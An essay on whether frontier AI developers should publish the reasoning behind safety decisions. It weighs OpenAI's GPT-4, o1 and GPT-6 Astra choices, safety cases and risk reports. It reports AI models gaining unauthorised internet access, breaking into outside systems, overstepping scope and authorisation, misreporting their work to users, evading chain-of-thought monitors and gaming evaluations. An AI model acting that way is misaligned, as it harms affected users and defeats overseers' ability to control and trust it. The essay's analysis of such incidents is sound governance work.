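# Should AI developers publish the reasoning behind controversial safety decisions?

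## The question, and how AI developers came to publish less

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide, largely on their own, whether to train a new model, when to release it, and whether to keep an earlier safety commitment. Bad decisions may harm people who had no part in them. Should the companies therefore publish their reasons? At present they publish some, share others in confidence with investors, governments or outside reviewers, and never write some down.

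In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that it did so because one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause also covered evaluation and ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), which draws on an OpenAI statement from 18 November. OpenAI now requires the environments where it trains such models to have no internet connection.

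So an outsider can learn what happened, but may also want to know why this breach justified stopping work on all the top models, what made it safe to start again on 1 October, and what would have kept the pause going. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (a method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards). The company calls its guidelines initial and expects them to change. Because they set a general standard, an outsider would need the argument that these particular runs met it to judge the restart.

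Finally, the outsider may want to challenge a step in the reasoning that looks wrong and get an answer from someone who could still change the decision. Published reasons make this possible, but a company can print a careful essay and ignore every reply.

### Developers, decisions and documents

A *developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A *safety-relevant decision* is a developer's choice that changes the risk its AI poses to people outside the company. The September pause and the decision to end it were both safety-relevant decisions. The definition is imprecise, because a hiring round or a new office lease can also change the risk slightly, but the disputes concern large choices such as releasing a model, withholding it, or dropping a commitment.

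Developers publish two kinds of document that bear on these choices. One is the *frontier safety policy*, in which a developer says in advance which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do about them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a planned release, and eight for halting development.

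OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates the limits of such a policy. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as biology, OpenAI commits to not deploying it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, the company requires safeguards even during development. Readers can learn from the framework when OpenAI will have to decide whether safeguards are sufficient, but not why it judged them sufficient for a given model, which is usually where people disagree.

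A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. It comes closer to the individual decision because it concerns one model, but test results seldom settle a decision by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes how several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Somebody still had to decide whether to release the models with those safeguards, weighing the remaining risk against whatever the company expected to gain.

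### Who may hear the reasons

A *rationale* means the reasons a developer gives for a decision, as opposed to the bare facts about it. A developer can share its rationale with others without making it public. The seven audiences that matter are staff, the board, investors, government, contracted reviewers, informal contacts and the public.

Staff usually hear the reasoning behind a decision first, though a large company may confine a sensitive argument to a few teams. The board hears what it needs to oversee management. OpenAI (2025) described an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and above it a board committee that oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. A committee with that power needs to hear the reasoning before the release.

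Developers give investors some reasons in funding talks and others in legal filings, where a careless sentence can lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a "quiet period" after the listing limited what the company could safely disclose until 14 December. The government audience includes agencies that test models before release, legislators who write the rules, and prosecutors who can go to court. California sued OpenAI in 2026 after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

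Contracted reviewers may see more than any other outsider. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access, as each evaluation requires, to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible. Informal contacts, including former colleagues, researchers elsewhere and journalists, see whatever insiders choose to tell them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, so a good deal of reasoning had already reached outsiders without being published.

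Audiences differ greatly in what they can do with a rationale. OpenAI's board committee can hold up a launch, and an employee can object or resign. A member of the public who finds a mistake can only write about it and hope that someone with more power reads the criticism, and they need access to the rationale to do that.

### From open research to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI is the usual example of how publication norms changed, partly because it began with such a strong promise. It started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* sums up its original purpose as benefiting society by making its findings public and royalty-free.

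The promise had weakened by 2018. In its Charter, a statement of principles from that year, OpenAI said that it still published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI did not cite competition as a reason to publish less, although it said elsewhere in the Charter that it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and would need substantial resources.

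OpenAI acted on the forecast with GPT-2, a text-generating model it announced in February 2019. It withheld the full version and released a much smaller one, saying publicly that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Some researchers replied that the company was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Outsiders could dispute the decision to withhold the model on its merits because OpenAI had named a specific harm that they could look for.

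In the same year, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money its models would need. According to The Fletcher School, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. OpenAI now had commercial reasons to publish less, in addition to the safety reasons.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training data or training method, citing both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such models. It did not say how much weight each reason had or which details each applied to. This matters because the two reasons lead to different policies. A developer could still share a dangerous detail with a government laboratory and trusted rivals, while a detail that is only commercially valuable could go to almost anyone except rivals. Readers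 can't tell from OpenAI's joint statement whether safety alone would have kept any particular detail secret.

OpenAI did publish a system card with the report, which discussed the model's risks in some detail. It also said it planned to show further technical information to third parties who could advise it on the trade-off. Compared with readers in 2018, readers in 2023 learned more about what might go wrong with a new model and less about how the company had built it. The 2018 forecast was roughly right about this change, though not about the reasons for it.

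### How much developers disclose in 2026

Since these episodes, disclosure has increased in some ways and decreased in others. More companies now publish rules for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025, whereas no company had published one before September 2023. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of them legally required.

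Developers disclose little on other matters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred indicators, each measuring whether the company discloses a specific item. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic scored more than 3 on the 34 indicators about what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and cost.

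The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and most of that gain was lost in 2025. The fall can't all be read as a loss of openness, because the researchers rewrote the index between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Of the hundred indicators, 55 are new and only 9 are unchanged, and several of the old ones were made stricter. The same study has stronger evidence that companies are disclosing less. Fourteen companies prepared transparency reports for the 2024 edition, and only seven did for 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the high scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

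The index has a more basic limit for this question, because it measures disclosure of facts. Its indicators on release cover whether a developer discloses its release stages and risk thresholds. Another covers whether an internal or external body reviews core issues before deployment. None covers why the company released, delayed or withheld a model, so a developer's score doesn't show whether it has explained its controversial decisions. The figures also describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are now old.

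*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, went against this trend. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The measure is log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. Developers typically guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The paper gives a value of about 0.91 for GPT-4, more than three years after OpenAI declined to describe that model's training.

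Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also explained the decision to publish. He wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures across the industry outweighed that concern. His explanation is short, but unlike the joint statement in the GPT-4 report, it includes the drawback and the benefit of publishing and which of them prevailed.

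Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the series. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. If the fit is right, the pace of progress at a leading developer changed in February, and outsiders could first see the change in this measure in November. The acceleration may be less sharp than it looks. thezvi doubts that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but notes that the researcher Toby Ord suspects it may be and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. Microsoft soon published a comparable figure for one of its own models, and thezvi called on Anthropic to do the same or explain why it considers the measure a poor one.

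### Why the question sharpened in 2026

For most of this history the typical controversial decision was a release, which gave outsiders a model to test and a system card to read. In 2026 more of the important decisions were delays or pauses. OpenAI paused training in September. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). People who spoke to Mills said that both companies also had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some staff thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

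Her sources are anonymous and she does not say how many held each view, so her account is good evidence that the argument exists but weak evidence of who is winning it. Several employees told her they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The companies dispute this. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Outsiders have no good way to judge who is right without seeing the reasoning behind particular decisions.

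Test results have meanwhile become a poorer substitute for that reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. As tests become less reliable, decisions depend more on someone's judgement about what the tests missed. If the developer keeps the model inside the company, it may not publish a system card, since those accompany releases. The model may still pose risks outside the company, and the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

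## What counts as publishing the reasoning behind a decision

People who ask AI developers for more transparency may want any of four things. Some want facts, such as what the company decided and what its tests found. Some want a justification, meaning an argument that would support the decision if its premises were true. Others want the *operative reason*, the one that actually led to the decision, whether or not the company stated it. Others want the company to answer their objections. A developer can provide any of these without providing the next.

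Suppose a developer delays a model by six weeks, announces the new date and publishes its test results so far. Readers have the facts, but they don't know why those results call for a six-week delay, or any delay. The company then explains that it needs the time to finish testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons. That is a justification, and a good one if the tests really take six weeks. But suppose the executives had already agreed to the delay because a new data centre was running late, and the tests happened to fit into that time. Everything the company published is true, but a reader who took the justification for the actual reason would wrongly expect another delay the next time the biology tests overran.

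Suppose the company mentions the data centre as well, and a biologist replies that these tests would miss the danger however long they ran. If nobody at the company answers, outsiders know the real reason for the delay but not whether the company has thought about the problem.

A justification is useful even if it didn't influence the decision. Outsiders who want to know whether the delay was a good idea can check the argument about the tests and ignore the executives' motives. They need the operative reason when they want to predict what the company will do next or decide how far to trust it. The operative reason is much harder to find out, and a group may not have a single one. For example, one executive may vote for a delay because they fear misuse, and another because of the data centre. Memos written before the decision are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but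 outsiders rarely see them. They usually have to infer the reason from what the company gave up and what it did next.

### Reasoning transparency and a five-point test

In his 2017 essay *Reasoning Transparency*, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a standard for written analysis. He wanted readers to see how an author had reached a conclusion, and so how much to change their own minds in response. He recommended that authors open with a summary that links each main conclusion to the material behind it, say which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

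The support for a claim can be anything from close study of the research to a vague impression from conversations with experts. Muehlhauser asked authors to be open about which kind they had, not to have strong evidence for everything. This makes the standard usable for AI developers, who often have to make decisions based on weak evidence. A company could meet it by writing that it released a model mainly because three senior researchers found a worrying test result unconvincing.

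Muehlhauser was writing about research, which ends in a belief, whereas a company's decision ends in an action. His advice to flag the most important considerations and the confidence in each claim carries over directly. But a company also rejects other options, accepts drawbacks, and may later change course. With these added, a good rationale should cover five points:

1. The alternatives considered: which other options the company took seriously, and why it rejected them.
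2. The cruxes. A *crux* is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would change their mind about the decision.
3. The confidence in each crux, in numbers or plain words, and what kind of evidence it rests on.
4. The costs admitted: what the decision makes worse, and for whom.
5. What would reverse the decision: a finding or event that would lead the company to choose differently.

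A developer can cover all five points in a page, and a dishonest one could do so with an invented story. The fifth point makes inventing a story riskier because it requires the company to predict its own behavior. If the stated condition is met and the company does not change course, readers learn that its stated reason was probably not the real one. The test does not measure whether a company replies to critics, but critics who know the cruxes at least know which claims are worth disputing.

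### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before answering. Researchers call this writing the *chain of thought*. OpenAI showed users only a model-generated summary of it, and explained why in a short passage of its launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*.

Most of the passage concerns safety. A company that reads a model's chain of thought might catch it planning to manipulate a user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or suit users' preferences. It also did not want users to see the text that might result. The company said it decided to hide the raw text after weighing several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring.

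OpenAI considered one alternative, showing the text to all users. It trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the text in its answers, to make up for part of what users lost. It did not discuss giving the text to outside researchers, or to business customers willing to accept unpolished output. Either option would have addressed the worry about ordinary users' experience, though perhaps not the worry about rivals.

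The monitoring argument is clear enough to dispute. A critic could object that monitoring doesn't require secrecy, since OpenAI can read a text that its users also read. OpenAI would likely answer that if customers saw the text, the company would be under pressure to clean it up, which would make it less useful for monitoring. But OpenAI only lists competitive advantage as a reason, without explaining it. If it would have hidden the text for that reason alone, refuting the monitoring argument would not have changed the decision. The GPT-4 report had the same problem.

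A later remark suggests that the commercial reason mattered a good deal. In January 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told Reddit users that the company would soon show more of the chain of thought. He said the drawback of showing all of it was competitive distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the text. One Reddit reply is weak evidence of the reasons for the decision four months earlier, but it is more specific than the launch post.

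OpenAI did somewhat better on the third point. It said that monitoring depended on the chain of thought being legible and faithful, meaning that the text reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. It was right to flag this assumption, but it did not say how likely it thought the assumption was to hold. It also admitted that hiding the text had disadvantages but did not name any. An obvious one was that software developers who built on o1 paid for the hidden text as part of the output but could not inspect it when an answer went wrong. OpenAI also did not say what would change its mind.

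OpenAI now does the monitoring that was only an option in 2024. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, it monitors full chains of thought when staff use such models and runs a parallel system on all outside use in which the model operates tools. This is some evidence that OpenAI was sincere when it gave monitoring as a reason.

The assumption behind the 2024 explanation looks weaker than it did. GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes could. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests with such instructions, and it calls preserving the ability to monitor a core goal. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer model is even better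 at evading such monitoring in some tests. It also reports stronger protections against unauthorised distillation, so copying remains a concern too. If monitoring stopped working, the 2024 explanation would lose its main safety argument, but a reader still couldn't tell whether OpenAI would then show users the model's chain of thought.

### OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do long tasks with little human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*.

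OpenAI itself has said little, and most of it comes from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that any safety decision involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users. In the statement carried by Veja, Jain added that OpenAI wants internal development to be safe too, but sets an extremely high standard for models it releases. Jain also said the model had improved on "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* defines as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard.

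Most of the detail about the tests came from the Journal's reporting, which other outlets repeated. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, relied on external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it was doing. The Journal also reported more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Rai attributes that finding to the newspaper, while Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, attributes it to Jain. The difference matters to anyone who later wants to hold OpenAI to its explanation, because the company can disown a paraphrase more easily than a quotation.

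The cruxes are the best part of this rationale. Jain named two failings and implied that OpenAI would have released the model if not for them, which is clearer than the list of factors in the o1 post. But the terms are vague. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly said what the terms meant. He took "scope and authorisation" to mean that a model should pursue its task without overstepping the limits on what it may do. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, read the phrase similarly. Outsiders could therefore guess what the terms meant, but not how far the model had overstepped its limits.

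Jain doesn't mention alternatives in the quoted remarks. One was a restricted release, and Anthropic had done something similar. Veja reports that Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April because it was too good at finding software flaws, then released a derived version under tighter restrictions in June. OpenAI may have had good reasons to reject a restricted release, since a model that oversteps its instructions is a problem even with trustworthy users. Another option was to keep using GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company. Jain's contrast between internal and released models suggests a different standard for internal use, but doesn't show whether the model met it.

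The company did not give failure rates or a figure for the threshold. Baronchelli, who supported the decision, told the Science Media Centre that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Test scores alone would not have been enough to show this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that its decisions also draw on observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. So an outsider would need to know how staff had combined the evidence and how sure they were of the result.

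Jain did name one downside, losing a more persistent model. The commercial costs were larger, but Jain doesn't mention them in the quoted remarks. OpenAI scrapped the model the day before its developer conference, and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected critics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A company that gives up this much for a stated reason probably means it. But safety may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI's agents had recently broken into outside systems and another incident would have badly hurt its reputation.

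The explanation is least satisfactory on what would reverse the decision. Jain implied that a model that met the bar could be released, and on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the September explanation but gives no account of how the new model passed where the old one failed. OpenAI did publish a system card. In the passages that thezvi quotes, the company reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (which check whether a model acts as people intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

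That is close to the second of the failings that had ruled out GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.2 is much better than GPT-6.1 on this measure and only a little worse than GPT-6, which OpenAI had also judged fit for release. Perhaps the company lowered its standard, or had always cared mainly about scope. A published threshold would let readers tell these explanations apart. Barez had also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the problem's cause, so he wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. A reversal condition that referred only to the original tests would not have satisfied him.

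### Safety cases and risk reports

A developer can't explain much of its reasoning in a few remarks to journalists. Safety researchers have proposed two longer forms. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) defend one of them, the *safety case*, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as energy and transport, where companies once showed that their systems were safe by following design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics said that these rules did not lead companies to examine the safety of the whole system.

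Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. The developer first sets an objective that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million a year. It then argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. It supports this with red lines for dangerous capabilities, and with test results and outside testers' reports showing that the model stays below them. Finally, it states how long the argument holds. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better tools and prompting, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case.

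A document like this would do well on three of the five points. The developer has to state the claims its conclusion depends on and its confidence in each. The limits on how long the case holds also give readers some idea of what would reopen the decision. But the document would leave out alternatives and costs, because it only addresses whether the system is safe enough. A company could have a sound safety case for a model and still hold it back because it lacked the computing power to serve customers.

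In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that companies should publish *risk reports* instead of safety cases. A risk report would compile the evidence about how much catastrophic risk a company poses now and in the near future. It would cover security incidents, cases of misbehaving models, whether the company had kept its commitments, what employees thought of the danger, and where the evidence was too weak to rule a risk out. After any redaction, it should still contain nearly everything an outsider needs to estimate the risk. The company would not have to state its own estimate.

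Greenblatt's main objection to safety cases was that a researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. The company will also want the case to look good, and Greenblatt thought it very likely that a company would carry on even if it could not make a good one. He doubted that companies would write serious cases about the risks that worried him most, so outsiders would have to rely on the underlying evidence anyway. Because people disagree widely about those risks, he thought evidence was more useful than one company's argument. He also did not think it was enough to check whether companies complied with their safety policies, which he called extremely weak and vague.

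Buhl and colleagues would require a developer to show that it followed its own policy and to justify that policy, including the choice of thresholds. A vague policy would therefore make for a weak case.

The strongest reply to Greenblatt, which he sets out himself, is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. In a risk report, the default is less clear. Suppose a company avoids running a test because it fears the result. Its risk report will contain little evidence of danger, and readers may conclude that going ahead is fine. In a safety case, the missing test leaves a gap in the argument, and readers would naturally conclude that the company has not shown its model to be safe.

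Greenblatt accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that the criticism "this case is poor" would alarm anyone enough to force a halt. He also expects employees working on safety cases to be less likely to look for evidence of danger. As a compromise, he suggests that a company might include a safety case in its risk report, where reviewers could criticise it, and say openly when it could no longer argue convincingly for safety.

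The value of requiring a developer to make its case depends largely on what happens when it fails. Greenblatt expected companies to carry on, but that looks less certain than it did in 2025 because OpenAI has since paused training and shelved a model. Neither decision tests that expectation directly, because OpenAI attributed the pause to a security incident and the shelving to test results. If OpenAI's proposal to make safety documentation a condition of continued training is adopted, a weak case could stop a run, and the burden-of-proof argument would be strong. As long as a company can publish a weak case and proceed, outsiders would learn more from Greenblatt's report.

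His report also has a weakness as a rationale. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must explain why the information it presents is enough, not just collect it. A company that published a full risk report with no estimate of the risk would give readers good information for reaching their own decision, but wouldn't explain why it made its own. Greenblatt's compromise fixes part of this. The company would still need to add a page on the options it rejected and the downsides it accepted, which neither a safety case nor a risk report requires. The same applies to a policy change, such as Anthropic's in 2026, where there may be no single system to assess.

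Even a complete document may not reflect what the decision-makers thought. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) observes that writing a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. It argues that this evidence is becoming less reliable, because companies work under time pressure and AI can generate coherent documents that nobody has properly understood. An executive who approves a release based on such a document can't have been persuaded by the details of its argument. The same problem applies to risk reports.

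Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker sign a personal statement saying that they understand the decision, the system and the safety argument well enough, and listing what they do not understand. An assessor could then check whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict what follows from it and revise it when challenged. This comes closer to revealing the actual reason for the decision than a safety case alone, although a person may understand an argument perfectly and act for other reasons. The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company and for a much more speculative argument about human extinction, but they have not yet tried their tests of understanding in practice.

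## The argument that developers owe the public their reasons

A developer doesn't owe outsiders a full rationale just because they would learn a lot from it. A grocer can keep the reasons for closing a shop private, even though they may interest the whole street. People who think AI developers have less freedom to withhold their reasons usually point to the danger of AI.

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, disagreed about whether Anthropic had made a certain commitment or had only let people believe it had. One argued that a company building a technology that might drive humanity extinct must meet a much higher standard than people do in normal conversation. The commenter said such a company owes society firm commitments that it keeps, and must justify its decisions to the people it is making them for.

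Another commenter objected that pressing a company to justify its actions slows all of them down. Anthropic presumably thinks that its failure to act could also end in extinction, the commenter said, so it could tell its critics that they too must meet a higher standard before getting in its way. The commenter also denied that the critic was speaking for humanity, saying that almost nobody wanted an explanation of this policy and that the largest interested group was probably Anthropic's customers, who mostly wanted more models.

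The case for a duty is easier to examine as an argument with four premises:

1. The decision exposes people outside the company to a serious risk that they have not accepted.
2. Anyone who does that owes those people reasons that they can assess.
3. Telling the reasons in private to a board, regulator or reviewer does not discharge the debt.
4. The costs of publishing the reasons do not outweigh the debt.

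If all four are true of a decision, the developer should publish its rationale. One or more may be false of other decisions, so the argument can't show that developers should always publish their rationale.

### A serious risk that outsiders have not accepted

If a released model helped a novice make a biological weapon, the victims could include people who had never used a chatbot. Customers at least agree to terms of service, and investors choose to invest, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the agents that broke into its systems.

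A developer might answer that a rival would have built the same system within months, so its own decision made little difference to anyone's safety. That may be true of a particular release, but it fails as a general excuse. If three companies are each about to release a dangerous model, each can point to the other two, and nobody has to answer for a danger that all three created. The excuse is also hard to reconcile with a developer's claim to be more careful than its rivals, which implies that the risk depends on who builds the model. If the developer denies that, it loses one of its better reasons for building the model at all.

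The excuse also depends on facts that outsiders can't easily check, such as how close the rival is and whether it would speed up in response. A developer that relies on the excuse should include these facts in its rationale, because they are central to its decision.

The LessWrong commenter's point about inaction is better. Withholding a model that finds software flaws, for example, might leave hospitals open to attack for longer, so a delay can need explaining as much as a release does. The point is also an argument against critics who want a developer to stop until it has satisfied them. But a developer can owe people an explanation without owing them a veto, and it could act first and explain a few days later.

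### Reasons that outsiders can assess

In the Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska gives the usual argument for why governments owe the public their reasons. People can't hold officials to account without knowing what they are doing and why, and secrecy shuts people out of decisions they have to live with. The public can't vote an AI developer's executives out of office, but it can protest, sue, switch to a competitor or ask a legislature to act, and it needs the developer's reasons to know whether it should. This is a reply to the objection that developers, like chemical plants, may owe the people they affect safety but not an explanation.

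The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes a related argument that John Stuart Mill made about voting in 1861. He thought people should vote openly because a vote affects others, and that voters should answer even to those who had no vote, such as women at the time. The public is in a similar position with AI developers, because their decisions affect people who have no part in making them. Mill also warned that a voter whose choice is visible may end up answering to a powerful individual instead of the public. For a developer, that individual might be a large investor.

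Outsiders need reasons they can check. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), describes how officials defend controversial policies by citing evidence they won't show. Alberto Gonzales, then the US Attorney General, said warrantless surveillance had been extremely helpful in protecting America from terrorist attacks, but that he could give no examples because the programme was classified. A developer does much the same if it says its internal tests satisfied it but doesn't publish them. Sagar concludes that citizens need either the evidence or some reason to trust that officials have withheld it fairly.

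The owner of a chemical plant can reasonably say that obeying the law is enough, because a legislature debated the emission limits in public, an inspector has visited, and the owner can rely on reasons that others have already given. Frontier AI has little of this so far. Most of the safety rules that developers follow are voluntary, so legal compliance doesn't show that anyone outside the company has assessed the risk. Compliance will become a better defense as the law gets stronger. If an agency with enough skilled staff enforced a public limit on risk, a developer could answer many questions by pointing to the agency's published findings.

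Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, argues that the ideals of representation, liberty and equality create duties of transparency for private actors as well as public ones. He adds that the same ideals permit concealment in some settings, including deliberation and dissent. On this view, a developer could owe the public its reasons for a decision without having to publish a full record of its internal deliberations.

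It also doesn't matter much that few people have asked developers for their reasons. They may not know there is a risk to ask about, like villagers who live below a dam and don't know it is cracked. Low demand is a reason to keep the published explanation short.

### Whether telling a few people is enough

One objection is that people let central banks, doctors and defence ministries make risky decisions without explaining each one to the public, so it might be enough for a developer to explain itself to a competent board or reviewer.

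*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) defends this kind of trust. Citizens have to obey a law even when they think it mistaken, so its authority can't depend on their approving its content, and so needn't depend on their knowing it either. They instead authorise a government to decide within limits they have set. They can therefore authorise a policy whose details are secret, as long as they know that the secret exists and someone checks that officials stay within the limits. A committee with access to the secret can check now, and the public can check once the material is no longer sensitive.

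A legislature gives a central bank its mandate, a defence ministry answers to elected politicians, and a patient can ask a doctor why a treatment is necessary and then refuse it. Nobody has authorised AI developers in any of these ways. A developer largely chooses its own board and reviewers, and outsiders have set few limits on what it may decide. It could reply that it is a private company and was never the public's agent, but then it can't claim the trust that people give to their agents.

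Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reject the reply. They argue that private decision-makers are also, to varying degrees, agents of the public, and that agents can use secrecy to serve themselves. They discuss algorithms that make decisions about people such as job and loan applicants. Their argument would have to be extended to cover a developer's decision to train or release a model, though that decision affects more people, who have even less chance to opt out.

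Proper delegation also has weaknesses. The 2018 article concedes that oversight committees depend on the secret-keepers for information, and that members may go easy on a government run by their own party. One remedy it discusses is Germany's system, in which majority and opposition parties take turns chairing the committee, but a developer's board has no opposition party.

Defence ministries also argue that secrecy is necessary. The UK government refused to release the Cabinet minutes in which ministers discussed military action in Iraq. The Attorney General argued that ministers must be able to challenge each other in private, above all on the most sensitive questions. In her Blog of the APA essay, Mokrosinska quotes the Information Commissioner's worry that disclosures of the most significant meetings would then always count as exceptional cases. She thinks the problem is general, because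 once a grave enough threat can suspend the duty to be open, each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold again, until no limit remains.

She does allow that people may later be glad officials acted in secret, even though nothing justified it at the time. An AI executive might hope for the same vindication. But the executive would be risking other people's safety. A later judgment would be of little use to those people if the decision turned out badly, and a good outcome might have been luck.

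So a developer doesn't meet its obligation to the public by explaining its decisions to people it has picked. It might meet it by explaining them to a regulator with a public mandate, full access and the power to stop a release. Premise 3 is probably too strong as a claim about every possible private audience, but it holds for most of the private audiences developers have now.

### Whether the costs are too high

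Publishing a rationale may help rivals, spread dangerous details or make staff less frank with each other. Some rationales would help rivals much more than others. Nobody should publish a rationale that includes instructions for making a virus, so premise 4 is plainly false of some documents. It is harder to settle who gets to decide which documents those are.

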